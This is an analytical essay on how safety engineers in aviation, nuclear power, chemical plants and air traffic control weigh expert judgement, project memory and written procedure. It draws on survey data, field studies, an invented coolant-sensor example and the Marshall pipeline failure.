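# Expert judgement and project memory in hazard and release decisions, from aviation and nuclear power to frontier AI

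## Hazard and release decisions and what they draw on

Safety engineering tries to keep technical systems, such as aircraft, nuclear reactors and chemical plants, from killing or injuring people. It starts from hazards, which are states of a system that can lead to harm if conditions turn unfavourable. Fuel vapour in an aircraft's tank is a hazard on every flight, although on almost every flight nothing ignites it.

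Engineers and managers in these industries repeatedly make two kinds of decision. In a hazard decision, they judge whether the controls on one hazard are good enough, given how bad the accident would be. In a release decision, they judge whether a whole system may enter service, launch, return to use or keep running. A release decision depends on many hazard decisions, but engineers and managers must also judge whether the list of hazards is close to complete, which no hazard decision covers. Companies that develop frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, now make release decisions too, but have a much shorter history of doing so.

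### Who prepares, reviews and signs

In the United States, a manufacturer needs a type certificate, the government's approval of a design, before it can sell a new kind of airliner. The manufacturer does the safety analysis and must show that the design complies with the regulations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then decides whether it agrees. The FAA's guidance on aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), separates these two roles.

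In practice the line is less clear, because the FAA can authorise a company to perform specified engineering, manufacturing and airworthiness functions on its behalf. *Organization Designation Authorization*, a summary of the scheme by the law firm Adams and Reese, explains that a unit inside the manufacturer may review design data, find that they comply and send the FAA a data package. The FAA reviews the package, and only the FAA issues the certificate. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2015), the US Transportation Department's auditor, described one manufacturer that approved about 90 percent of the design decisions for its own aircraft. So one group of engineers often prepares an analysis and another group at the same company accepts it.

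Airlines also make a release decision before every scheduled flight. *§ 121.663 Responsibility for dispatch release* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, allows the captain and a dispatcher (a specialist who plans the flight from the ground) to sign the release only if both believe the flight can be made safely.

Nuclear power in Britain relies on the safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The operator writes and owns the safety case, and inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assess it using ONR's guide, *Safety cases*. ONR expects named, suitably qualified and experienced people within the company to produce each safety document. The operator grades each document by the potential harm if things went wrong. The grade determines how much peer review and independent assessment the document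 gets, and whether it goes to a Nuclear Safety Committee for advice. The International Atomic Energy Agency's requirements also have the operator assess safety first, then someone independent verify the assessment, and the regulator receive the result when licensing calls for it.

Reactor operators must also, in effect, renew their permission to run the plant. ONR expects a full review of the safety case at least every ten years, ending in a judgement on whether the plant is fit to operate until the next review. If a reviewer finds a major shortfall during the review, the operator should act at once rather than wait for the final report.

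### Judgement, memory and paperwork

All of these people draw on some mixture of expert judgement, project memory and documented process.

Expert judgement is a conclusion that a qualified person draws from knowledge and experience rather than from a fixed rule or calculation alone. Strigini (1996), in *Engineering judgement in reliability and safety and its limits*, calls it "informal inference from complex evidence". Assessors ask experts for different kinds of judgement: whether an analysis has left out a cause of failure, whether an assumed probability is realistic, and whether the whole system is acceptable for use. Strigini, who works on the reliability of computer systems, expects experts to be fairly good at spotting flaws, because they recognise cues they have met before, but he has much less confidence in the probabilities they give for rare events.

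Project memory is what people and records keep from earlier projects, such as old hazard lists, past decisions and stories of failures. It partly overlaps with service experience, the record of hours, failures and repairs that a design builds up in real use. A repair record from an older aircraft helps a new project only if somebody there knows it exists.

Documented process is the set of written analyses, standards, procedures and sign-offs that a decision is supposed to follow. The FAA treats judgement as more fundamental. Its 2024 guidance offers methods to supplement the engineering and operational judgement that forms "the basis of any showing of compliance", and the edition it replaced, *System Design and Analysis* (1988), has nearly the same wording. Practitioners seem to agree. In the survey reported in *System Safety Practice* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018), respondents generally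 accepted that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and project memory. The British nuclear regulator, ONR, is warier, and its list of symptoms of a poor safety case includes expert judgement invoked "without sufficient rigour and challenge".

### The basic methods

The simplest document is the hazard log, a running list of every hazard the team has identified, with its causes, rating, controls and the person responsible for it. The rating usually comes from a risk matrix, a grid of severity against likelihood in which some cells are acceptable and some are not. In the FAA's version, a "hazardous" failure is allowed at most about once in ten million flight hours (10⁻⁷ per hour), and a "catastrophic" one, with multiple deaths and usually the loss of the aircraft, at most about once in a billion (10⁻⁹ per hour).

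To find hazards, engineers work from the bottom up with a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), listing the ways each component can fail and tracing what each failure does to the rest of the system. They also work from the top down with a fault tree, starting with the accident and working back to the combinations of failures that could produce it. An AND gate in the tree means that several things must fail together, and an OR gate means that any one of them is enough. Engineers at chemical plants favour the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which a team goes through the design pipe by pipe and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse" to flow, pressure and temperature. For "no flow", the team asks what could stop the flow in that pipe and what would happen next.

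A probabilistic risk assessment combines the probabilities of individual failures into the probability of an accident, often for an entire power station. A safety case uses the results of the other documents as evidence for its claims.

Each of these methods has a step that relies on people to think of what could go wrong. The FAA's first step is the functional hazard assessment, in which the team goes through what each system does and asks what would happen if it stopped or malfunctioned. The FAA acknowledges that this assessment needs experienced engineering judgement to make sure the list of failures is complete.

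### A sensor that fails without warning

In an invented example, a manufacturer is designing an airliner with a large power converter under the cabin floor. A pump pushes coolant through the converter, and the moving coolant holds open a small hinged flap in a sensor in the pipe. If the flow stops, the flap closes and a controller shuts the converter down before it overheats. But debris can jam the flap open, and the sensor then indicates healthy flow whether or not coolant is moving. The FAA calls this a latent failure, meaning one that nobody detects when it occurs.

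**Identification.** The documented process supplies an FMEA form with a row for the sensor. The obvious entry is "loss of signal", which is harmless because the controller then shuts the converter down. The FAA warns that an FMEA typically covers only the dominant ways a part can fail. One engineer adds the jammed flap from project memory, recalling sensors from an earlier aircraft that came back from the repair shop with their flaps stuck. The engineer needs expert judgement to see that this applies to the new design, which uses the same coolant in similar pipes.

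**Severity.** A jammed flap has no effect by itself. If the pump then stops, the converter overheats and may catch fire. The FAA's definitions of "hazardous" and "catastrophic" apply, but they don't specify how long this casing would contain the fire. A fire specialist sees from the layout that flight-control wiring is close by and rates the outcome catastrophic. That judgement alone makes the target a hundred times stricter than it would be for a hazardous outcome.

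**Likelihood.** The pump fails about once in 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵ per hour), and nobody disputes the figure. The sensor's jam rate is harder to establish. The supplier quotes 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, but the repair records of the earlier aircraft imply ten times that. FAA guidance lets applicants check an assumption against experience with similar parts, provided they allow for differences in design, use and environment. How much to allow is a matter of judgement. The team's reliability engineer picks the higher figure because the supplier tested with clean coolant.

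The arithmetic is short. Just before a check, the chance that the flap has already jammed is roughly its jam rate times the hours since the last check. Multiplying by the pump's failure rate gives the rate of overheating:

| Jam rate | Time between checks | Chance that the flap is stuck, unnoticed | Overheating per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's figure, 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 500 hours | 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ |
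| Old repair records, 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 500 hours | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ |
| Old repair records, 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 hours (every flight) | 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻¹⁰ |

A mechanic's check every 500 hours just meets the limit for a catastrophic failure if we use the supplier's figure, but misses it by a factor of ten if we use the old repair records. If the fire specialist had said "hazardous" instead, the same check would have met the numerical limit with either source.

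**Choice of control.** Under the rule, applicants should first eliminate hidden failures where practical, usually by monitoring. If that isn't practical, they should shorten the time a failure can stay hidden, for instance with automatic tests at power-up, before resorting to maintenance checks at long intervals. The team first considers a second flow sensor but rejects it on the basis of project memory, since debris jammed both sensors of a pair on the earlier aircraft. Someone then proposes a temperature sensor downstream. The thermal engineer points out that stationary coolant carries no heat to it, so the reading would hardly change while the converter overheated. They settle on a test at every power-up, before the pump starts, when the flow sensor should read zero, so a jammed sensor will show up as a nonzero reading.

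The hazard log now has a line with a cause, a rating, a control and a reference to a test report. It probably doesn't mention the debris or the rejected alternatives. Years later, a team that wants a faster start-up could delete the test without knowing why it was there. Tim Kelly of the University of York, whose list of safety-case traps ONR reprints, gives a similar warning about safety cases that claim every identified hazard is acceptably controlled and cite the log, when the real argument is less straightforward.

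**Sign-off.** Procedure determines who signs, but not what they ask. An independent reviewer asks why there is no thermal cut-out on the converter itself, which seems the obvious solution. A senior engineer replies that an earlier project tried one and it kept tripping in hot weather. There is no record of this, only the engineer's recollection, so the reviewer has to decide whether to accept it or ask for a test. A low calculated probability of failure would not settle the question either, because under the FAA's guidance, meeting the 10⁻⁹ figure is insufficient if relevant experience indicates that the failure can occur.

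The three sources are hard to separate even in a case this small, and the rule itself draws on the other two. The 10⁻⁹ limit goes back to British regulators working on Concorde in the 1960s. They used the accident record to put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, and roughly estimated that a tenth of those came from aircraft systems, which gave 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred possible catastrophic system failures, a convenient round number, and divided the 10⁻⁷ equally among them to get 10⁻⁹. The FAA has kept this standard because the safety achieved in service has been acceptable.

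It is more useful to ask what each source contributes to a safety decision, and when it fails, than to ask whether the decision rests on judgement or rules. The form gave the team an occasion to discuss the sensor, but a team in a hurry could have written "loss of signal" and collected every signature without that discussion. An engineer remembered the jammed flap, but that memory would have been unavailable if the engineer had retired. The fire specialist may be wrong about the casing. Regulators worry about the paperwork too. In June 2026, the British nuclear regulator, ONR, replaced two older guides with one, hoping to make safety cases documents that operators use again, rather than ones they produce mainly for the regulator (*Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication*, 2026).

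### What different kinds of study can show

Researchers have studied these questions in several ways, each with limits. A survey can reach many practitioners, but it captures only what they think they rely on, and Strigini notes that people tend to be unaware of how they reach their judgements, even in tasks they do very well. An observer in the room might catch the remark about the repair shop, though only at a handful of sites and seldom just before an accident. Inquiries can reconstruct a single decision in great detail, but because they start from a disaster, they provide little evidence of how often the same reasoning ended well. Gleirscher and Nyokabi went through more than 370 incident and accident reports from aviation, road vehicles and railways, and found them generally uninformative about subtler root causes.

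Having separate teams analyse the same system shows how much the result depends on who does the analysis. Agreement between the teams doesn't make them right, since they may all have left out the same part, such as a flap. Analysts can also test predictions statistically against what happened, but the rarest failures don't provide enough data. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than three centuries to accumulate a billion flight hours.

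## Surveys of what safety engineers rely on

The claim that safety decisions depend mainly on expert opinion and project memory comes from an online survey that Gleirscher and Nyokabi ran between July and September 2017. They advertised it in LinkedIn groups, on mailing lists and in other places where safety engineers discuss their work, and personally invited more than 20 people. Of the 124 people who answered at least some of the questions, 93 finished the survey.

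The respondents chose to take part, and Gleirscher and Nyokabi estimate that between 0.1 and 5 percent of the members of each channel where the survey was advertised did so. Respondents could name several industries, and far more named aerospace (54) and automotive (51) than power generation, including nuclear (19). Of the 119 who stated their experience, 27 had under three years and 20 had more than 25. The researchers estimate that the profession is a hundred to a thousand times larger than their sample, and that general conclusions would need about twice as many answers. But a bigger sample recruited in the same way would still lean towards engineers who like discussing safety online, and they may think differently about experience from those who don't.

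### What the respondents valued

Gleirscher and Nyokabi asked respondents to rate the value of each of seven sources of knowledge for safety decisions, from very low to very high. The percentages below come from the counts in their appendix.

| Source of knowledge | Median rating | High or very high | Very high alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience from safety-related projects | Very high | 92% | 52% |
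| Expert opinion | High | 84% | 28% |
| Hazard lists from earlier projects | High | 80% | 39% |
| Accident and incident reports | High | 70% | 32% |
| Inspection checklists | High | 53% | 14% |
| Co-workers' recommendations | Medium | 42% | 8% |
| Management recommendations | Medium | 17% | 6% |

Respondents rated project experience highest by a clear margin, and only eight of 97 rated it medium or lower. They rated recommendations from management lowest, with 43 of 96 choosing low or very low, even though managers also take part in release decisions.

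The sources in between are harder to rank. Expert opinion comes second if we count everyone who rated a source high or very high, but falls to fourth, behind old hazard lists and accident reports, if we count only "very high" ratings. The paper lists accident reports among the top three, although more people rated old hazard lists high or very high (77 of 96, against 67 for accident reports). Expert opinion leads old hazard lists by only 80 people to 77. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of seven or eight points on each percentage.

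### From "valued" to "mainly depends on"

Gleirscher and Nyokabi hypothesized that practitioners' work depends mainly on expert opinion and on experience from similar projects. They concluded that the data support this hypothesis, but they used an acceptance criterion rather than a statistical test. The criterion required the median ratings of expert opinion and project experience to be high or very high, both to be among the three most valued sources, and the median respondent to agree that senior practitioners outperform junior ones.

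The criterion is fairly easy to meet. Five of the seven sources had a median of "high" or better, and expert opinion would have dropped out of the top three if only "very high" ratings counted. Most people in any profession will agree that its senior members are better at the job, as 73 of the 92 respondents with a view did here. Meeting the criterion shows that these practitioners value both sources highly, which is weaker than the headline claim.

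The bigger problem is that the list had no entry for standards, calculations or test results, so respondents could not rate them against expert opinion. Respondents could add sources in a text box, and a few added specifications, independent assessment and monitoring logs from systems in service, as well as imagination and "gut feel". But people often ignore such boxes, so the small number of additions is weak evidence of how much the other respondents value test results.

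Several of the listed sources are also documents. An old hazard list is part of the documented process of the project that produced it, and becomes project memory when a later team uses it. The same is largely true of accident reports. High ratings for these sources therefore favour good record-keeping as much as judgement. The ratings support the claim about project memory better than the claim about expert opinion, because three of the four top-rated sources consist of lessons from earlier projects or accidents.

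The question asked what engineers value, and the source they value most may not be the one that settles a decision. In the example of the jammed coolant sensor, the team would probably name the engineer who remembered the old repairs as its most valuable source, but the regulatory limit of 10⁻⁹ ruled out a check every 500 hours.

### Standards and written evidence

Design engineers answered very differently in a survey by Main and Frantz (1994), where 87 percent cited standards and codes as a key source of safety information, more than cited any other.

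Both results can be right. Design engineers need to know the requirements their design must meet, and they can look those up. About half of the 2017 respondents described themselves as safety practitioners, whose job includes asking whether meeting the requirements is enough. For a hazard that the standard doesn't mention, an experienced colleague is more useful than the standard. The surveys were also more than two decades apart, and their questions differed, with one about the "key source of information" and the other about "value for decisions".

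Gleirscher and Nyokabi did ask about standards elsewhere in the questionnaire. Of seven possible obstacles to safety work, vague safety standards got the fewest "high impact" ratings, 34 of 97. The standards may be clear enough, or practitioners may not rely on them enough for vagueness to matter. A better survey would list standards, test results and expert opinion together and ask respondents which of these, had it been different, would have changed the outcome of a single recent decision.

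In *Evidence Management for Compliance of Critical Systems with Safety Standards*, Nair and colleagues (2015) surveyed 52 practitioners about how they manage safety evidence, which comes closer to asking what people actually do. According to Gleirscher and Nyokabi, expert judgement and checklists were among the methods those practitioners used most often to assess arguments and evidence. Yet barely half of the 2017 respondents rated checklists highly. People seem to use checklists a good deal more than they value them, which is another reason not to treat ratings of value as a measure of dependence.

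*Managing Security Evidence in Safety-Critical Organizations* (2024) cites Nair's finding that practitioners usually check by hand whether the evidence is complete and what a design change affects. A test result therefore influences a decision only after somebody has judged it relevant and good enough.

*Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025), a thesis on protecting safety-critical products from attackers, similarly reports that people still play an important part in assessing the quality of evidence, and that companies struggle with gaps in competence and vague guidance in standards. Individual teams did a lot to manage their evidence, but their companies had no framework for managing it across the organisation. The thesis is only indirect evidence about safety practice because it covers security rather than accidental failures.

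Researchers who study occupational safety distinguish evidence from expertise differently. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *What OSH practitioners need from an evidence centre* (2025), an interview study, counts expert advice as a form of evidence, alongside research, data and analysis. The American Society of Safety Professionals (ASSP) describes research in which organisations most commonly gathered evidence by comparing themselves with similar organisations, paying for expert advice, consulting their workforce and drawing on policy networks. Participants accepted anecdotal information as valuable, but not hearsay. By that standard, the senior engineer in the sensor example could offer the story of the thermal cut-out that kept tripping as evidence only if he had been there.

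### When everyone relies on the same expert

Gleirscher and Nyokabi warn that a company that relies too much on its experts can turn them into a single point of failure, meaning one part whose failure is enough to bring down the whole system. Relying too much on similar projects can lead engineers to apply an old conclusion to a system it doesn't fit, or to never update it. Engineers interviewed by Borg and colleagues in 2016 had trouble trusting and updating old analyses of design changes. If the new airliner in the sensor example had used a different coolant, the jam rate from the old repair records would have looked just as reliable, but it could have been badly wrong.

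The respondents were more worried about too little experience. Of 98 people, 56 said that inexperienced safety engineers have a high negative impact on safety work, about the same share as for erroneous hazard analyses (56 of 97) and more than for schedule pressure (43 of 95) or budget cuts (37 of 98). Some of this may be professional pride, since more than half of the respondents had at least eight years' experience. But Chen, Goodrum, Metoyer and colleagues (2018) report a similar complaint in *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* The practitioners they studied found safety cases helpful for discussing safety across disciplines but had too few experienced people to work on them, which suggests that a written safety argument still needs someone who can judge its quality.

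Safety practitioners also seem to learn mainly from more experienced colleagues. When Gleirscher and Nyokabi asked what improves practitioners' skills, 72 of the 90 people who gave an opinion agreed that juniors learn from seniors. Only 38 of 83 agreed that juniors learn from accident reports, even though 67 of 96 had rated such reports highly as a source for decisions. So keeping the reports may not be enough to teach juniors what they contain.

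The usual protection against one person's mistake or absence is to have a group do the analysis. Wang and Wagner (2018), in *On groupthink in safety analysis*, studied such groups at seven companies for signs of groupthink, in which members seek agreement at the expense of criticism. They surveyed 39 people and interviewed 17, including software developers, safety managers, and sales and purchasing staff.

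They found many examples of it. The ten leading ones include team members keeping their opinions consistent with those of senior safety experts, and non-technical members staying silent. Technical members overestimated their ability to avoid risks. Safety analysts froze documents on their own initiative, which can leave conclusions out of date. Even the internal safety assessor, whose job is to be sceptical, rationalised the safety work when presenting it to a third party.

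Deference to the senior expert matters most for the survey's main finding. If five reviewers follow the senior expert, the file shows six signatures, but only one person has really judged the hazard. Each of the five may be acting sensibly, because the expert is probably the best judge in the room. But if the expert is wrong, the group offers almost no protection.

Wang and Wagner trace the problem partly to group cohesion and insulation from outsiders, and their remedies include inviting an external expert and making key members impartial. They caution that their cases cover a limited set of industries and countries. We also can't determine from interviews and questionnaires whether the teams that agreed too readily missed more hazards than the others.

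### Cost and influence

Experts can judge a hazard correctly and still be overruled on how to handle it. Gleirscher and Nyokabi asked how often economic factors strongly influence the handling of hazards. Of 99 respondents, 36 percent answered "often", 48 percent "rarely or occasionally" and 9 percent "never". The rest didn't know.

An earlier version of the paper, *Safety Practice and its Practitioners* (Gleirscher and Nyokabi, 2018), concluded that cost-benefit questions seem only rarely to compromise safety. The abstract of the August 2019 version calls safety "occasionally a cost-benefit question", which is closer to the data but still mild. "Rarely or occasionally" covers both an engineer who has seen this once in a career and one who sees it every few months, and more than a third of respondents picked the strongest answer available. But economic influence isn't necessarily harmful.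 For example, a team that picks the cheaper of two equally good controls has also let cost influence how it handles a hazard.

Many respondents felt that other people undervalued their work. Of 95 people, 62 rated the value of their own role as high or very high, but only 35 thought colleagues outside safety would do the same. Nine said they had difficulty arguing for their findings. Another complained of being involved so late that colleagues saw safety as "a late check in the box".

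Of the 95 respondents who expressed a view, 70 agreed that accidents help practitioners argue for safety. So engineers use the memory of a failure to persuade managers as well as to spot hazards, and a question about sources of knowledge would not reveal this use in persuasion.

### Where the methods run out

Gleirscher and Nyokabi also asked whether the available standards and methods are adequate to ensure safety in seven kinds of application, most of them highly automated. Applications based on AI and machine learning were rated lowest, with a median of "not adequate". Of the 79 respondents who gave an opinion, 48 chose "not adequate", 23 "slightly adequate", eight "adequate" and none "very adequate". For highly automated air traffic control, half of the 72 who gave an opinion thought the methods adequate or very adequate.

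These opinions are about the machine learning of 2017, well before today's frontier AI. It is also unclear how many respondents had worked on machine learning, because it wasn't among the fields they could pick to describe their work. They were more divided about the older techniques in general. Of 97 respondents, 48 agreed and 31 disagreed that methods such as FMEA and fault trees have become too difficult to apply to complex modern systems.

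Engineers who find the standards inadequate have to rely more on judgement. But engineers working on a new technology have few earlier projects to draw on, so the source these respondents valued most is also scarce.

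## Field studies of nuclear, chemical and air traffic control operations

Field researchers ask people about particular decisions, and sometimes sit beside them while they work, whereas the surveys asked engineers what they value in general. For *Operational Decision-making in High-hazard Organizations*, the safety researcher Jan Hayes (2013) used this approach to study a nuclear power station, a chemical plant and an air navigation service, which runs air traffic control.

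Hayes focused on operational managers, the most senior people on shift. They supervise the staff in the control room and out in the plant, and report to managers who are further from daily operations. Their most important release decision is whether to keep a system running when it has just done something odd.

Most of the evidence comes from semi-structured interviews, in which the researcher brings a list of topics but lets the conversation follow the interviewee's account. Hayes also observed people at work and read company documents. She reports the results as stories, with long quotations from the managers, and deliberately concentrates on cases where things went right. This follows the tradition of high reliability research, which tries to explain how some organisations run dangerous technology for years with very few serious failures.

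Many senior managers would expect a study of safety decisions by operational staff to find very little. Hayes quotes an oil refinery executive who said, "There's nothing to study because it's all written into our procedures."

### Three sites and their rules

The nuclear station came closest to the executive's picture. It had two reactors and about 650 employees, roughly 170 of them in operations. Its written operating instructions strongly influenced what shift managers did, and the managers also shared firm expectations about how a shift manager should handle a problem.

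At the chemical plant, which used and made highly flammable and toxic materials, the shift manager was the most senior person on site outside office hours. Some problems led the manager to shut down part or all of the plant immediately. The shift managers believed they made conservative decisions based on good judgement and experience, and that rules and procedures played no significant part. They may be right, but people can also stop noticing a rule after following it for many years.

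The air navigation service was Airservices, in Australia, where Hayes visited the control centre in Melbourne and the operations room and airport tower in Sydney. Its managers can't simply switch the system off, because aircraft already in the air still have to land. They put most of their effort into preventing difficulties by managing maintenance and working conditions. If equipment still fails or the weather worsens unexpectedly, they concentrate on what could go wrong next and how to recover.

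### The line in the sand

The nuclear shift managers dealt with a developing problem in two stages. They began with the station operating instructions, which set limits on how the plant may run. Engineers work out these limits from analyses outside the shift managers' knowledge and experience. If the plant has gone beyond a limit, the manager does what the instructions require.

Sometimes something is wrong even though the plant is within every limit. The manager then sets an extra limit, which Hayes calls a "line in the sand", for that situation alone and shuts the plant down if it reaches that limit.

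Suppose a cooling pump starts to vibrate, and the operating instructions allow the reactor to keep running. The shift manager decides to carry on as long as the vibration stays below a set level and the standby pump is available, and to shut down otherwise. The crew then knows what to watch, and if the standby pump fails at three in the morning, they can shut down without debating whether one more night would be all right.

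In *Use of safety barriers in operational safety decision making* (2012), Hayes points out that official operating limits spare people many on-the-spot choices between safety and production. In situations that the rule writers didn't foresee, managers can get the same benefit by setting a limit of their own, a "line in the sand". They have to set it before a shutdown becomes inconvenient and then stick to it, because a manager who moves the limit whenever the plant gets close to it is again deciding under pressure.

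### Barriers and calculated risk

Hayes found that the managers at all three organisations decided where to draw the line by looking at the state of the safety barriers, meaning the equipment and actions that stop a hazard from becoming an accident or limit the harm. They didn't try to work out the risk from first principles.

This makes sense given what a shift manager can find out. Even the airliner's design team, with plenty of time, had two very different figures for the sensor's jam rate. A shift manager may have only an hour and may face a combination of faults that nobody has seen before. The manager can't look up a failure rate for that combination, but can send someone to check whether the standby pump starts.

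Barriers and risk are still closely related, since a barrier reduces the chance of an accident, the harm it would do, or both. Thinking about barriers also lets managers combine the rules with their own expertise. Of the three groups, the nuclear managers were the most sensitive to changes in the state of their barriers and the most conservative. The chemical managers, who gave rules little credit, also seemed to base their decisions on barriers they had lost or might lose.

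Counting working barriers gives little information about how good they are or whether one cause could disable several of them. In the airliner example, debris had jammed both sensors of a pair, but anyone counting barriers would have counted two. A fault tree can expose a shared cause like this if the analyst thinks of it. Formal risk assessment still depends on judgement. In Hayes's words, such systems "replace one large judgement with lots of smaller ones".

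### A reactor shut down on a doubt

One of the nuclear managers described a decision that no procedure covered. The station had taken one reactor out of service for routine maintenance and inspection while the other kept running. During the work, staff discovered that an internal weld had unexpectedly failed. The shift on duty became heavily involved in deciding how to repair it.

A different shift manager later came on duty and asked the technical specialists whether the running reactor could have the same fault and, if so, what the worst credible damage would be. The specialists couldn't rule out the fault or a significant gas release, although there was no risk of radiation escaping from containment. The manager then shut the reactor down.

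Hayes introduces the case to show an experienced manager acting in a situation the procedures didn't cover, but it also illustrates reasoning from barriers. The manager wanted to know whether something meant to contain the gas could still be relied on, and how bad things could get if it couldn't. Neither question was about how likely the fault was, and the specialists probably couldn't have given a useful number for that.

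The running reactor turned out to have a similar fault, but engineering analysis then showed that no gas could have leaked. The station had lost a week of generation. The manager who had taken the reactor offline told Hayes that, on the balance sheet, he had done so "for no good reason" and that he had acted on a "gut feeling". The site manager openly congratulated him on making the right decision.

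Hayes uses the story to argue that we shouldn't judge safety decisions by their outcomes. The shift manager was also too modest, because his suspicion about the weld was correct and the analysis showing that the fault was harmless came only after the shutdown. The site manager's reaction probably mattered too, because a reprimand would have taught every other shift manager to wait for stronger evidence.

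It is harder to tell whether his threshold for shutting down was right. A manager who shut down over every unresolved doubt would have many similar cases to report, but the station would produce much less electricity. To judge the threshold, we would need to know how often managers had similar doubts and kept running, and what happened when they did.

### What the stories are for

The managers also told one another the stories that Hayes collected as data. In *Knowing stories that matter*, Hayes and Maslen (2015) examined how experts in hazardous industries use stories when making decisions that the rules don't cover.

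Experts use some stories as parables to maintain what Hayes and Maslen call a "safety imagination", the ability to picture what a decision could lead to. A story may be about an afternoon when the system behaved in a way that nobody on shift could explain, and many involve no accident or even a near miss. Such a story can change how an operator works for the rest of their career, and colleagues retell it as a reminder that they don't fully understand the system they run.

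They also imagine stories to test a decision before they make it. Some picture themselves walking into the modified plant with their young child in their arms, or phoning the family of someone who has been hurt. Others imagine reading about the decision in the news. One senior design engineer, about to check the calculations of much younger colleagues, asked them, "who have you killed today?" These stories produce no new data, but they make a gap in the evidence harder to ignore. However, they probably push people towards caution even when the danger is remote.

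Other stories teach technical lessons about the system, often from small anomalies that interest only the people who operate it. Companies don't usually think of these anomalies as incidents, so they rarely record them in an incident database. The nuclear station had a comprehensive incident reporting system, but it was largely irrelevant to the shift managers' safety decisions. Hayes and Maslen argue that reporting systems fail as a means of learning because they don't support learning through stories. An entry might read "valve stuck, replaced", while a colleague telling the story would add what the crew thought was happening and why they took forty minutes to suspect the valve.

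This may be why respondents to the 2017 survey had more faith in learning from senior colleagues than from accident reports. In *Buncefield stories*, Hayes and Maslen similarly argue that changing a technical standard after a disaster doesn't improve anyone's safety imagination, because people have to absorb the lessons into the way they work.

Stories can be unreliable because people retell what is vivid, which may not be typical, and details change in the retelling. The experts clearly value their stories, but that doesn't show that teams with more stories make better decisions. A crew that hears about a false alarm could also learn to ignore the next alarm.

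### The cracked pipeline at Marshall

In 2010 an Enbridge oil pipeline broke near Marshall, Michigan, and caused one of the largest inland oil spills in US history. The company had known for years that the pipe was severely cracked.

The relevant standard had different requirements for cracks and corrosion defects. Enbridge's engineers treated a crack more than 50 inches (1.3 metres) long as a corrosion defect because corrosion had started the damage. That allowed them to estimate the pipe's remaining strength with a less conservative method, and they made several other optimistic assumptions. The result indicated that the pipe didn't need repair. If they had assessed the damage as a crack, the company would have dug up the line to inspect it and probably repaired it. Instead, the line stayed in service and failed five years later.

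Enbridge's engineers had evidence of serious damage to the line. The US National Transportation Safety Board's investigation concluded that they had put significant effort into making sure the line complied with the standard, rather than into considering whether it was safe to leave in operation. The nuclear shift manager, by contrast, stopped because the specialists couldn't rule out serious damage, even though no rule required him to.

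The failure at Marshall involved judgement as well as rules, because the engineers had to use judgement to classify the defect and to choose the method and the assumptions. Their expertise gave them more ways to reach the answer that kept the oil flowing. A novice following the standard literally might have seen a long crack, applied the section on cracks and ordered a repair. People usually criticise novices for following standards so literally. A design engineer in Hayes's later research said that younger colleagues don't see the reasons behind a standard's requirements and "apply the standard just like a cook book".

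The standard also depends on the judgement and interests of the people who wrote it. The presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil-well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico criticised safety standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which is also the industry's lobby group. One representative described the standards as the "lowest common denominator", a level that almost every operator could easily meet. Compliance with such a standard is weak evidence that a particular plant is safe.

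Provan, Rae and Dekker conducted an ethnographic study, closely observing safety professionals at work, and distinguished "safety work" from "the safety of work". Safety work is what people do in the name of safety, including audits, forms, meetings and reports. The safety of work is how well the organisation prevents harm. Enbridge's strength calculations were safety work, but they did not make the pipeline safer. They may have made it more dangerous, because a completed calculation gave people a reason to stop worrying.

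Other research suggests that some paperwork achieves little. The construction-safety researchers Hallowell and Gambatese compared the return on different safety programmes and found that written safety policies, record-keeping and incident investigations were among the lowest. Support from senior management, the selection and management of subcontractors, and employee involvement ranked highest, with job hazard analyses and inspections in between, but they didn't investigate why. A ranking by direct return could also easily leave out the value of records that are useful mainly because they let somebody else check a decision later, as the Marshall investigators did.

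### Controllers who rebuilt their control room

Hayes relied mostly on what managers told her. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (2024) draws on fieldwork in which she also listened in beside air traffic controllers and watched them work. She studied four facilities that pass aircraft to one another: the control towers at Boston Logan and Bedford airports, a radar facility for the middle altitudes, and a centre in New Hampshire for high-altitude traffic. She visited in 2000–01, 2002 and 2017.

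Controllers work under detailed national rules, but their airspace varies so much that no two facilities operate in quite the same way. A controller who can't accept another aircraft answers "unable", and the colleague who offered it has to hold it in airspace that may already be crowded. This leads to arguments, which the controllers must settle quickly because the aircraft keep moving. Vaughan found that the work always combined standard procedure with improvisation. When a new national rule or device didn't suit their airspace, controllers adapted it among themselves. Since the 1990s they have also had a legal right to take part in designing such changes.

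In January 2004 the FAA moved the radar controllers from Manchester, New Hampshire, into a new building shared with Boston's controllers. Planning had taken years, and both groups had trained extensively on the new equipment. The controllers had sat elbow to elbow in small, dark rooms where they could overhear one another. The new room was large, bright and high-ceilinged, and its deeper workstations put them further apart. One controller said it was like moving "from a shoe box to an airplane hangar". Supervisors sat inside a ring of desks with only three openings and couldn't reach their controllers quickly enough.

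The Boston and Manchester controllers were supposed to learn each other's airspace. Boston's controllers learned Manchester's easily, but the first two Manchester controllers to train on Boston's more complex airspace failed. The Manchester group was already receiving Boston's higher salary, which caused resentment, and some senior controllers retired early.

Managers, union representatives and controllers from both groups then redesigned the operation. They split the ring of desks into two smaller rings with four exits each, and divided the airspace into northern and southern areas, with some sectors shared and others left to one group. They tied pay to the difficulty of the airspace a controller had qualified to work, so nobody had to move up. Senior controllers taught the local way of working during and between shifts. The facility later became a model for other mergers of large and small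 radar units.

In the old rooms, controllers could overhear their colleagues, which helped them notice conflicts that somebody else was dealing with and so was in effect a safety barrier. The planners of the new room didn't preserve it, and the controllers noticed the loss when they started work there. But Manchester's move fell between Vaughan's second and third periods of fieldwork, so her account of the first months presumably depends more on records and later recollections than on what she saw.

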